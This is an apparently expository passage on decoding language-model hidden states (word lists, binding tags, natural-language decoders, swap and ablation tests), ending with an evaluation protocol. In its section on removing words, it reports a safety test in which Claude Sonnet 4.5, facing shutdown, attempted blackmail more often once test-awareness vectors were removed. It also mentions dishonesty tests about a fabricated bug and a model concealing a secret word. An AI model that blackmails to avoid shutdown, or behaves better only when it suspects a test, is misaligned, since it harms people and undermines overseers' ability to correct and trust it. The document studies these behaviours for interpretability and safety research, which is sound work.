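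### What the "red ball" reading would need

In the sample prompt, the middle dictionary ranked "I", "red" and "ball" highly at the word "ball". *Inside LLaMA 2* suggests that these words may label the ball as a "red ball". This would be binding by position if the words are more than traces of the earlier text.

The prompt continues with "my girlfriend likes the larger ball", which provides a check. If the list describes the object, "larger" should replace "red" at the second "ball". If the list only collects earlier words, "red" could remain. However, "red" is further from the second "ball", and distance alone might lower its score. A sentence such as "The ball next to the red cube is blue" avoids this problem. At "blue", a list that reflects binding should rank "ball" above "cube", although "cube" is closer. One would have to repeat this with many colours and objects, and then change the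 state to see whether the model's answers change too.

The same post proposes that Llama 2 can hold several sets of words in one state by using several dictionaries. This is the scheme with $A$ and $B$, except that the dictionaries supply the directions. If $e$ stands for input vectors and $u$ for output vectors, the two scenes become

$$e_{\text{red}}+e_{\text{ball}}+u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{cube}} \quad\text{and}\quad e_{\text{blue}}+e_{\text{ball}}+u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{cube}}$$

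which are different vectors. The two dictionaries of Llama 2 7B differ enough to leave room for such a scheme, but in the readings so far, no dictionary keeps a particular object's words together. Storing "blue" as an output vector would also have a side effect, since it would make the model more likely to say "blue" next.

Evidence for the proposal would have to show that a word moves from one dictionary's list to another's when its partner changes, and that changing one list affects the model's answers about only one object. A further obstacle, according to the post, is that words stored with one dictionary look like noise when read with the others. The post adds that one can't tell whether the noise in these readings is in the model or comes from inaccurate dictionaries.

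### Tags that mark which items belong together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that language models do use tags. They told a model, for example, that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. Most of their experiments used LLaMA 30B, a larger model from the generation before Llama 2.

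They subtracted the first country's state from the second's and averaged the result over 500 samples. The countries themselves cancel out in this average, which leaves the difference between the two tags. Adding that difference to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags but leave the countries in place. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as expected if the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

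Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. Swapping both sets at once should restore the original pairs, and accuracy did return to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags don't seem to just record where each word stands in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information that attention uses so that the two names or the two countries traded places, the model's answers barely changed.

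They also used tags from one task in another. With three people and three countries, guessing would be right 33% of the time. The model was right 88% of the time with tags from the same task, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 31% with random vectors. The tags therefore seem to depend little on the subject matter, although accuracy was only 47% with tags from the least compatible task. Every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families used tags, but they also found a question-answering task that the model solved in another way.

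Further tests could usefully follow *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), which computes its tags from half of the entities and tests them on the other half. This guards against tags that work only for particular names.

A word list for the state at "France" would presumably look the same with either tag, although the tag determines whether the model connects France with Alice or Bob. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a method that uses the tags. Separate probes detect names and countries, and the method joins those with matching tags into statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". This recovers what a word list omits, but someone has to choose the types of items and relations beforehand, so the method can't find statements outside those types.

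### How models find the matching item

Later work examined how a model uses this information to answer a question. According to *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), researchers have found a small set of directions that encode the order of the pairs, and changing a state along these directions attaches an item to a different partner. This suggests that a model finds "Bob" by using stored information that he was in the second pair.

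Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, show that order is only part of the explanation. They took the state at the end of one prompt, just before the answer, and inserted it at the same place in another. A short example shows how this separates three possible mechanisms:

- The prompt that receives the state contains "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves.
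- The prompt that supplies the state contains "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves.

If the inserted state means "the second pair", the model should output "jam". If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the model should output "ale". If it contains a pointer to the answer in its original prompt, the model should output "pie".

All three mechanisms occurred in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, order largely determined the answer for groups near the beginning or end. In the middle, order accounted for only about 20% of the answers of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and the other two mechanisms became more important. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula that predicted the model's answer probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical. A formula using only order scored 0.44, slightly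 worse than assuming that all the answers were equally likely.

Just before the model retrieves the answer, the state seems to contain a pointer to the answer word rather than the word itself, and the pointer works only if the word is in the text. Inserting the state from a prompt with the answer "cod" into a prompt that didn't contain that word didn't make the model say "cod", but inserting the state from one layer later did. A word list for the earlier layer could therefore lack the answer even though the state already determines it.

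Bindings also have to change when the facts change, for example when someone moves an object from one box to another. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, identified a small group of attention heads that pass on updated bindings in Gemma and Llama models. Attention compares a *query* vector from the current position with *key* vectors from earlier ones. The binding information was clear in both types of vector in Gemma, but mainly in the keys in Llama. A method for decoding bindings in one model family may therefore need changes to work in another.

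### Facts about two people in one state

A single state can contain facts about two people in different formats. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) used 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each character's description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or honesty. Bogdan and Lindsey recorded the layer-45 states of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers, at the full stops. They then trained a probe to identify the trait of every character described so far.

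The probe contains several linear classifiers, which Bogdan and Lindsey call *slots*, and it learns which slot to use for each character at each position. Its accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four. These figures include characters from much earlier in the text, whose traits are hard to decode. A probe that always recognised the current character's trait and guessed the rest would score about 27%, and one that also recognised the previous character's trait would score about 46%. The second slot therefore improves accuracy by about as much as decoding the previous character's trait would, and the probe did learn to use it that way.

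The weights of the two slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so "this character is patient" and "the previous character is patient" use mostly different directions. The traits also had different patterns of similarity in the two slots, which means one set of directions is not just a rotated copy of the other.

These slots are the closest thing yet to several dictionaries in one state, though they separate current from previous characters and not input from output words. For a related experiment, Bogdan and Lindsey constructed two vectors for each trait $x$:

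$$v^{\text{current}}(x) = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{this character has } x], \qquad v^{\text{previous}}(x) = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{the previous character has } x]$$

Both kinds of vector are averages of states at the words that name a character's trait. Together they form a small dictionary for each role. The improved version of the middle dictionary averages a word's own states over many sentences, which gives only the first kind of vector, so it could easily miss a trait that a state has stored for the previous character.

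The model uses the two formats for different purposes. When a list included "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and the question was who came after Alice, the model used the information about Alice stored at Bob's words. When the question was whether the list contained anyone tall, changing that information barely affected the answer, but changing the states at Alice's own words did affect it. So even if a decoder correctly finds "tall" at Bob's words, the model may not use that information to answer a question about who is tall.

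Models can make mistakes when one word has two bindings. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B barely beat the 50% expected from guessing, and several much larger open models often answered incorrectly. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled the difficult sentences most consistently, but it isn't clear how. They might store both bindings in one state or spread them over neighbouring positions.

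The Jacobian lens doesn't solve binding either. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. The list would fit a text about eight spiders with injured legs, though a reader will probably assume it means that a spider has eight legs. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may well arrange its concepts into relations and roles that the lens can't show.

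### Decoders that write phrases and sentences

One response is to decode states into phrases or sentences. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* uses a method close to a dictionary. It computes a direction for each candidate phrase from the phrase's text, then compares that direction with the state. If the candidates are "red ball" and "blue ball", the scores could show which fits better. But this method can only choose among the candidates it is given, whereas a decoder that generates text can produce other phrases.

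The simplest such decoder is the model itself, as in the Patchscopes test from the previous section. If the state at "ball" is inserted into a prompt written to elicit a description, the model might produce "a red ball". This method needs no training and can express a relation directly.

However, the wording of the description is weak evidence of binding, because the model has to produce a grammatical phrase. If a state contained "yellow" and "banana" but nothing linking them, the model would probably still write "a yellow banana", because bananas are usually yellow. A fair test would include blue bananas as often as yellow ones. With two colours and two objects, a decoder that guessed which colour went with which object would be right half the time.

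Other decoders are trained to answer questions about a state. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this approach with LatentQA. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes later versions called *Activation Oracles*, which are language models that receive another model's state along with a question in ordinary language. One could ask directly what colour the ball is, which no word list allows. The same paper describes StateWitness, which looks for deception by comparing the scores of two fixed answers. To test binding, one could similarly compare the scores of "the ball is red" and "the ball is blue" rather than rely on a freely written description.

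A *natural-language autoencoder* works without questions. It consists of two language models, a verbalizer $V$ that turns a state into a description and a reconstructor $R$ that turns the description back into a state:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; V(h) \;\rightarrow\; R(V(h)) \approx h$$

Training both the verbalizer and the reconstructor to make the reconstructed state resemble the original encourages the verbalizer to include the information needed for reconstruction. This provides a check that the other two methods lack, but it covers the description as a whole rather than each statement in it. If binding accounted for 1% of a state's squared length, a description could omit it and still allow a 99% accurate reconstruction.

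*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows what such descriptions can leave out. The paper combined states arithmetically to form analogies, in the style of "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The autoencoder's descriptions mostly named the target, which would be "queen" in this example, but rarely mentioned the subtracted word.

### When a decoder invents content

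All three kinds of decoder need much more compute than a lens, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that they can produce statements that have no basis in the state. The training of natural-language autoencoders shows this risk. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that both parts first train on states paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. The verbalizer therefore first learns to write plausible summaries, and it can fill gaps with whatever usually appears in them.

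A common objection is that a decoder may be doing *text inversion*, which means reconstructing the nearby text when its output is supposed to describe the model's internal state. How serious this is depends on what the decoder is being used to find out. If a decoder receives only a state and reliably reconstructs "red ball, blue cube" with the colours in the right places, then the state must contain the binding between colours and objects. But the reconstruction wouldn't show that the model had drawn any conclusion from the text.

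Researchers can test for text inversion by fine-tuning a model to conceal a secret word that never appears in the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same text to three copies of a model with different secret words. A verbalizer trained only on the original model produced a different answer for each copy, which text inversion can't explain. *Verbalizing Activation Differences* also recovered the secret word for most of the models it tested, by decoding the difference between the fine-tuned model's states and the original's.

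These results show that a decoder can find information that isn't in the text. But the information was a single word, which a word list could in principle show too, so the results provide little evidence that the relations in a decoder's sentences are correct.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises a related problem with descriptions that say a model believes it is being tested. Experiments that manipulate the internal state behind such a description can show that the state differs between tests and real use. But they would give the same results if the state recorded only that a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark, so the decoder may have identified a real difference and described it incorrectly.

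Bogdan and Lindsey's sentences about food and drinks would make a good test for sentence decoders. One could give a decoder only the state at "food" and ask who prepares it and who consumes it, with the names and verbs swapped in half of the prompts. If the decoder did no better than chance but still wrote confident sentences about Alice and Bob, the decoder would be inventing who did what. If it did better than chance on a model that can't answer the question itself, the state would contain a binding that the model doesn't use.

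## Testing whether a decoded word is present and used

If a word list shows "red" near the top at the position of "ball", a reader may conclude that the vector for "red" matches the state better than chance, that the state carries the concept of red, and that the model uses this concept, so that its output would change if another colour replaced red. These claims need separate tests, because a match doesn't prove that the state carries the concept, and the state can carry a concept that doesn't affect the output.

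### Controls for the match

A dictionary of random or rotated vectors shows what scores meaningless directions get, but not whether each vector in the original dictionary has the right word attached. To test that, one can keep the original vectors and shuffle the words among them. The shuffled dictionary fits every state exactly as well as the original, with the same scores and residuals, so a good fit is no evidence that the words are right. Shuffling should lower the share of lists that contain a word known to belong in them, such as an earlier word from the prompt. With 32,000 tokens, any given word would appear in a shuffled top ten about once in 3,200 states.

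A dictionary can easily outperform a fully shuffled copy of itself, because many dictionaries favour frequent words and frequent words are often correct. Shuffling only among words of similar frequency removes this advantage. A stricter test shuffles within families of related words, swapping "I" with "We" and "red" with "blue". If the original dictionary is no better than this shuffled copy at naming the word in the text, it detects only the family.

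Anyone who builds a dictionary has to choose a layer, list length, threshold and vocabulary. With 33 states per position, three list lengths and the option of subtracting a mean, one already has 198 combinations, and the best of them will look good on a handful of prompts by luck. To guard against this, one should make these choices on one set of prompts and measure the results on a held-out set with different sentences and target words.

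The third control plants a word by adding its vector to a state at a known strength, then checks whether the decoder finds it. With plain scores, part of the outcome is arithmetic, because adding 0.1 of a length-one vector raises that word's score by 0.1, apart from a small correction if the state is rescaled. The useful result is the strength at which a word becomes detectable. Suppose unrelated content shifts scores by 1/64 in either direction and the threshold is Llama 2 7B's calculated noise floor of 0.065. A word planted at 0.065 then crosses the threshold half the time, and one planted at about 0.09 crosses it 95% of the time. With the higher floor of 0.13 that Guha's measurements suggest, the 95% point would be about 0.18.

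Planting vectors from the dictionary doesn't test whether those vectors are correct. If the dictionary's vector for "red" is wrong, the planted vector is wrong in the same way, and the decoder still recovers it perfectly. A better test is to plant vectors from a second source, such as averages over many sentences, and decode them with the dictionary.

### Concepts that a prompt implies but never names

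A word from the prompt can score highly because the model has copied some trace of it. Prompts that imply a concept without naming it rule this out. One prompt in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes travellers who eat croissants, visit the Louvre and climb an iron tower. It never names France, so if "France" ranks highly, the model can't have copied it from the text.

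"France" could still appear in the word list by association, since its vector may overlap with the vector for "croissants". Two more sets of prompts help test for this. One implies France through different cues. The other keeps the original cues but implies something else, such as a bakery in Ohio that sells croissants under a poster of the Louvre.

For the first of these steps, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each concept. They averaged the states from prompts that implied the concept through different cues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. The probes don't depend on the Jacobian lens, so one can compare their readings with the word list.

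Another test is to name two words in the prompt and check whether the list shows the right one. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a history of choices between A and B that ended in A. The prompt stated that the last outcome had made the model either happy or sad, and told it to consider whether to repeat or switch. The lens showed "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Both words were in the prompt each time, so copying alone can't explain the difference.

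Even when the state carries a concept, the decoded word may not describe the text. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was in Python. They ran similar tests for tense, part of speech and capital letters. The instruction typically raised the lens reading for the imagined property's name by several standard deviations. A probe for the property itself, with the lens vectors removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline, whereas text that had the property moved it by three to six. "Python" in the word list was therefore a correct sign that the state carried the concept, but it did not mean the model had classified the code as Python.

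Mentioning a concept can have almost the same effect as instructing the model to think about it. When the model copied an unrelated sentence, a concept named elsewhere in the prompt reached the top of the lens's word list at some point in most trials. Telling the model not to think about the concept barely changed how often this happened, but describing the concept as irrelevant to the task made it less frequent. When the prompt didn't mention the concept, it almost never appeared.

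### Tracing a score back to the input tokens

For words in the prompt, one can calculate where a score comes from. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) splits a model's final hidden state into contributions from each input token. The split is exact for nearly all current transformers. With a single run of the model, one can also remove a token's contribution and see how the predicted probabilities change.

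The same approach can be adapted to a middle layer. In Llama 2, one runs the model once and holds three things at the values they had in that run: the attention weights, the divisors used in normalisation, and the gates that scale the units in each feed-forward block. Every layer is then linear, so each token's contribution can pass through it separately. If $c_i$ is the contribution of token *i* to the state *h*, then

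$$h = \sum_i c_i, \qquad \langle v_{\text{red}}, h\rangle = \sum_i \langle v_{\text{red}}, c_i\rangle$$

The second equation divides the score of "red" among the prompt's tokens. Suppose "red" scores 0.15 at "ball". If 0.11 of this comes from the token "red", the state contains a trace of that word. If 0.12 comes from the start token and only 0.01 from "red", the match probably reflects the constant that the model adds at every position. The same calculation could show which tokens produce the "I" that the single-word dictionary finds at "like".

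The sum is exact, but it isn't a complete account of cause and effect because it holds the attention weights and gates fixed, and these also depend on the tokens. If "red" changes which other word attention selects, the effect counts towards the selected word. A contribution from "red" may also encode something other than the colour, such as the presence of an adjective before the noun. The method also can't check a word like "toy" that isn't in the prompt.

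Oh and Schuler found that the models' predictions depended mainly on which words tend to occur together, and less on grammatical links or on which expressions refer to the same thing. The token "red" may therefore contribute to the state at "ball" because red balls are common in text, even if the model has not recorded that this ball is red.

### Swapping one word for another

To find out whether the model uses a word, one has to change the state and let the model run on. Gurnee and colleagues mostly do this with a *swap*, which exchanges the strengths of two words and leaves the rest of the state alone. Let $v_s$ be the vector of the word in the state and $v_t$ the vector of its replacement. Put them side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$. The two strengths, and the state after the swap, are

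$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and σ exchanges the two entries of $c$. The pseudoinverse finds the strengths that fit the state best when both words are fitted together, so overlap between them doesn't count twice. Written out, the swap adds

$$(c_s - c_t)\,(v_t - v_s)$$

to the state. For example, suppose the vectors for "spider" and "ant" have length one and a cosine of 0.5, and the state scores 0.30 for "spider" and 0.15 for "ant". The fitted strengths are 0.30 and 0, because the whole score of "ant" comes from its overlap with "spider". After the swap, "ant" has a strength of 0.30 and "spider" has none.

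The formula works with any dictionary, including one made from single-word runs. But vectors from those runs represent the states that words produce, and a later layer may respond to only part of each vector. A failed swap with these vectors would therefore be weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the word than a failed swap with lens vectors.

In the best-known example, Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" at every position changes the answer to 6.

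General damage to the state wouldn't reliably produce the answer that fits an ant, though it could produce a wrong answer. A more serious objection is that the vector for "spider" might already contain some of the vector for "8", so the swap would change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by applying swaps in different ranges of layers. At the median, swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the intermediate word worked only through a hidden answer component, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

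They repeated the experiment on 50 similar two-step prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top prediction 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, and 70% of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval around 70% runs from about 56% to 81%, so the difference between the models is uncertain.

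Arithmetic is a particularly clear case because inserting the same number at different steps should produce different answers. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the model computes 21, then 42, then 49. When either 21 or 42 was replaced with 63, the model continued the calculation from 63. Replacing 42 made 70 the top prediction (63 + 7), and replacing 21 made it 133 (63 × 2 + 7).

### Why many swaps fail

Another experiment tested whether the same swap changes the answers to several questions. If the middle layers represent France by a vector that many later computations use, replacing it with the vector for China should change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In this example, all three answers changed.

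Gurnee and colleagues then tested swaps in four categories of words, with four questions per category and twelve word pairs per question. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the size of the change raised this to 101, or 53%. Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, swaps of countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and swaps of number words in none of 48. Some swaps of months succeeded, but swaps of animals rarely did, and the two categories together had 34 successes in 96 trials.

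Swaps failed most often because the original word was already weak in the state. A swap changes the state in proportion to $c_s - c_t$, so it hardly alters the state when both words are weak. The cosine between the state and the original word's vector predicted success well, with countries highest and number words lowest.

Some swaps may have moved the state in the right direction but not far enough, which would explain why doubling the change helped. In the failed trials, the model usually kept its original answer, but the expected new answer often appeared further down its list of predictions. A double swap overshoots, however, and in the example above it would leave "spider" at −0.30 and "ant" at 0.60. The model might never produce such a state by itself, so success at double strength is weaker evidence that it normally uses the decoded word.

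In the arithmetic example, swapping the results 21 and 42 worked, but swapping the first two inputs, 4 and 17, had essentially no effect. The model seems to do the first addition in some other format and to represent only its result in a form the lens can detect.

### Splitting a concept into a word-like part and a remainder

The swaps show that the lens vectors affect the output, but not that they matter more than the rest of what the state contains about a concept. To compare the two, Gurnee and colleagues took the concept vectors described earlier, from the prompt "Tell me about [concept]", and split each into a word-like part, made of 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The word-like part accounts for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

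One experiment tested the word-like parts of the concept vectors and the remainders separately. The task was to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The model normally outputs "Soccer", but it outputs "Rugby" when the lens vectors are swapped. Across fourteen categories, swapping the lens vectors put the replacement in the model's top five predictions in 88% of trials. Swapping the word-like parts of the concept vectors did so in 59% of trials, and swapping the remainders did so in 5%.

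A second task gave a similar result. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its internal states and asked what it noticed. When they added the lens vector for "lightning" during the user's message, the model reported lightning without having mentioned it earlier in its reply. The word-like parts produced such reports nearly as often as the lens vectors did, while the remainders produced few, even at several times the strength.

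The researchers rescaled every change to the same size, which makes the comparison fair per unit of length but enlarges the word-like part. That part has 6–7% of the variance and so only about a quarter of the vector's length. The 59% therefore doesn't measure how strongly it affects the output at its natural size.

They also ran a version of the test closer to reasoning, using 90 two-step prompts and the probes built without the lens. A combination of 25 lens vectors explained roughly 10–15% of each probe's variance. Swapping the explained part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping the two lens vectors (60%). Swapping the rest of the probe did so in 28%.

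The researchers suspected that the remainder worked by causing later layers to write the concept in word-like form. When they swapped the remainder but held the strengths of the relevant lens vectors at their original values, the success rate fell from 28% to 6%. In the sport task, the same procedure reduced the success rate from 5% to zero.

### Whether the choice of vectors guarantees the result

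The Jacobian lens selects vectors for their average effect on the model's output. It is no surprise that vectors chosen in this way affect the output, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this for tasks in which the model names the concept. The problem goes further for the split. If *r* is the remainder after a pursuit with exact refits, it is perpendicular to every lens vector that the pursuit has chosen, so

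$$\langle v_t, r\rangle = 0$$

This inner product is the lens's estimate of how much *r* raises the score of word *t*. If "Rugby" is among the 16 chosen words, then by this estimate the remainder of the rugby vector should not make the model more likely to output "Rugby". The outcome isn't certain, because gradient pursuit only approximates the refits and the model isn't linear, but the 5% in the sport task is close to what the construction implies.

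The same is true of the procedure that reduced it to zero. In the last layers, the lens vectors are nearly the same as the rows of the output dictionary, so holding the strength of "Rugby" fixed in every layer comes close to preventing the model from outputting that word, regardless of how the information reaches those layers.

The two-step prompts are better evidence, because the word being replaced isn't the word the model outputs. The lens selects the vector for "spider" because it makes "spider" more likely, but that doesn't ensure that replacing it with the vector for "ant" will change the answer from 8 to 6. The split still has a weakness here, because the 25 lens vectors for China could include "Beijing" or "Chinese", which are answers to some of the questions. Swapping two single vectors, which succeeds 60% of the time, avoids most of this problem.

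A check that used no lens vectors supports the arithmetic results. The researchers replaced 21 and 42 with other values, using differences between average states from many calculations. In Opus 4.5, replacing 21 changed the answer at about 71% of the model's depth, and replacing 42 changed it at about 79%. The lens had shown each number reaching the top of the list at the same depth.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) discusses Anthropic's findings from the perspective of people outside the company. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote their part after several exchanges with Anthropic's researchers, stress that the lens is designed to find only words the model could say. In their view, the discovery is that the model also uses the same vectors for internal reasoning.

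Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, are more cautious in their part of the commentary. They point out that we should expect the lens to find vectors with large internal effects, so these vectors' wide influence doesn't show that they belong to a single system. Each might act through a different mechanism. But they don't consider the result trivial, because nobody could have predicted the whole set of effects from how the lens works. They find the evidence for a privileged set of representations strong, and the evidence that this set is unified suggestive but incomplete.

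For a word list, it is enough that each word, such as "spider" or "France", affects the answer in the way its meaning would predict, even if the words don't belong to one system. The experiments show this for many countries and intermediate results, but don't show it for most of the number words and animals tested.

### Removing words from the state

A swap tests one word at a time. Removing many of the listed words at once shows what depends on them in general. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens vectors from the state at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, because removing them would prevent the model from giving its answer.

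With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from near perfect to almost zero. Performance was essentially unaffected on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding an answer within a passage. On translation, summaries and analogies, it fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems dropped less when the model wrote out its steps, perhaps because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its hidden states.

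In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache suggest adapting an experiment in which people or animals learn to link two events across a delay. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic then proposed a version for language models, in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, removing the lens vectors harmed the model's prediction of the last word when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent.

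A word's effect can also depend on the layer. With sentences such as the one about croissants and the Louvre, the model had to name either the implied country or a different one. After the vector for "France" was removed from the early readable layers, the model could still name France when asked to, but it was about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. Removing the vector from the late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Testing only one layer and one task would have missed some of these effects.

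Removing a group of words can also show what the group does. In a safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The researchers removed 28 lens vectors that they had interpreted as signs that the model recognised the scenario as artificial. The share of responses in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The drop is partly a direct effect of the removal, because the removed vectors promote words such as "fake" and "simulation". The rise in blackmail is more informative, because the model doesn't need any of those words to refuse blackmail.

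Such experiments need a control for general damage, and a good one is a second model that shouldn't depend on the removed words. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted, which also made it more honest when it wasn't interrupted. On a test of whether it would admit to having fabricated a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The same removal left the original model at 0.25, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. On a second honesty test, the removal also raised the original model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so general damage may account for some of the trained model's increase from 0.05 to 0.23.

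### Listed but unused, used but unlisted

A word can be on the list without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages that never named the language they were written in and asked different questions about them. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the question. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer about the language to "French", its example of a famous author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But after the swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

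The results were similar across eight passages. "Spanish" correctly described the text each time, and the model used it for some tasks and not for others. However, the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the model could still have drawn on "Spanish" at the passage's own tokens when it continued the passage. The experiment therefore shows only that the continuation doesn't depend on the word at the question's tokens.

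In the line-length experiment described earlier, by contrast, the model broke its lines in the right place although the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the breaks. The swap alone proves little here, because if neither number has any strength, the formula adds almost nothing to the state and can't show whether the model uses the numbers. In the Spanish case, the word was present and the same swap changed other answers, so the lack of an effect on the continuation is more informative.

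A word's presence on a list is a reason to test whether the model uses it. A successful swap shows that the model uses the word at certain positions and layers to answer a certain question, but its answer to a different question may not depend on that word.

A word's absence is even weaker evidence. If planted words become detectable at a strength of 0.09 and "red" doesn't appear, the state probably doesn't contain that dictionary's vector for "red" at 0.09 or more. It may still contain the colour in another format, as part of a longer phrase, or at a lower strength. In one of Anthropic's tests of automated auditing, Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder suggested that the model had taken the user to be Russian from the start. The Jacobian lens showed no words related to Russia at those early positions. The lens may have missed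 the information, or the autoencoder may have produced a false description, and neither readout is enough to determine which happened.

### A protocol for a new middle dictionary

1. Choose the layer, list length, threshold and vocabulary on one set of prompts. Report results only from another set, with different sentences and target words.
2. Rank the full vocabulary, not just words from the prompt. Compare the results with a rotated dictionary and with one whose words are shuffled within frequency groups and within families.
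3. Plant vectors from a second source at a range of strengths, and report the strength at which the decoder finds 95% of them. Describe any missing word as "not detected above this strength".
4. For a word in the prompt, replace it with a related word and run the model again. Then divide its score among the input tokens.
5. For a word that isn't in the prompt, use several prompts that imply it through different cues, and others that keep the cues but imply something else.
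6. Before a swap, check that the original word has a clear strength in the state. Ask a question whose answer is neither of the two swapped words, as with the legs of a spider and an ant.
7. Repeat the swap with a third word that predicts yet another answer, and with a random change of the same size. Try several ranges of layers, and at least one task that shouldn't need the word.
8. Report the failed swaps along with the successful ones, and give the position, layers and question for every claim that the model uses a word.
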